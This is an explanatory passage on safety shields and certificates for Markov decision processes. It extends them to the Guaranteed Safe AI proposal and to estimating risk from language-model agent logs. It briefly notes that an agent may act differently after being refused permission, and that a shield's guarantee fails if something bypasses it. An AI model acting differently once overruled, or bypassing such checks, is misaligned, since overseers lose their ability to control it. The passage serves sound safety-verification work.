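A shield checks each action before a machine executes it and blocks actions that would break the specification in the model. A learned policy can choose among the remaining actions, so nobody has to verify the policy itself. For the strict rule "never crash", the shield allows an action only if some policy can avoid a crash forever from every possible next state. At the robot's junction, it would block both routes because each has some risk of a crash.

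A probabilistic shield allows limited risk. A simple version blocks an action if the crash probability is above 0.09 even under the best continuation, so it blocks the direct route (0.10) and allows the charger route (0.088). But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. If the robot can repeatedly take an action with a 1% crash risk and return to safety, the shield allows the action every time, and the probability of a crash within 100 repetitions is 63%.

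A certificate solves this problem. Let V be 0.09 at the junction, 0.04 at the charger, 0 at the goal and 1 at the crash. The shield allows an action only if the average next value of V is no higher than its current value. The direct route has an average of 0.10, so the shield blocks it. The trip to the charger has an average of 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.088, so the shield allows it. By Ville's inequality, every policy that uses this shield crashes with probability at most 0.09. A robot that can repeat a 1% risk would also have to record its remaining risk budget.

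The same construction can enforce a limit on CVaR if the shield's state includes the cost so far and V bounds the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds η, the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with η held fixed.

A shield's guarantee still holds only if the model's probabilities and the observed state are correct, at least one allowed action is always available, and nothing can bypass the shield. Pilots can bypass ACAS X because it only advises them. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed air traffic control instead of their TCAS advisory. Pilot procedures now give the advisory priority, but the system cannot enforce it.

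### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to provide similar guarantees for much more capable AI systems. The approach combines a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. For an MDP, these correspond to the transition probabilities, the temporal formula and a model checker that produces certificates. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach.

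A capable AI system could propose a policy together with a certificate, and a small checker could accept or reject the policy without analysing the system's neural network. This would help even if nobody can verify a very large network directly. As in parameter synthesis, an unreliable search is acceptable if a reliable program checks its result. The approach is convincing where a suitable model exists, although the checker still has to handle the size of that model.

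The world model is a more serious difficulty. ACAS X needs five variables and less than a minute of prediction, but a general assistant can affect people, software and organisations in ways that no one can list in advance. Supporters can reply that the proof only has to cover a limited task, but that leaves the system's other uses unverified. They can also reply that the model can include a range of possibilities instead of exact probabilities, but a wide range may leave no useful action that is provably safe.

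Developers can specify a near collision as a distance in feet, but harm in general has no such definition. They can prohibit specific events, such as sending data to an unapproved address, and prove a limit on those, but the guarantee does not cover harms they did not think to include.

A more modest approach is to fit a Markov chain to the logs of a language-model agent. An engineer assigns each logged step to a state such as "reading files", "running tests" or "asking for permission", estimates the transition probabilities and computes the chance of reaching a forbidden state. The calculation is easy, but the Markov assumption is even more doubtful than in the wet-floor example, because the agent's next action can depend on its whole conversation. Two steps with the same label may therefore have very different continuations. For instance, an agent may behave differently after someone has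 refused it permission, and the chain cannot represent this unless its states record the refusal.

The engineer can test the fitted chain on new logs by comparing its predictions for whole tasks with what happened. A good match supports the chain only for similar tasks and tools and the same version of the language model. It can justify a warning or a request for human approval when the estimated risk is high, but it does not prove a limit on the risk for tasks unlike those in the logs.
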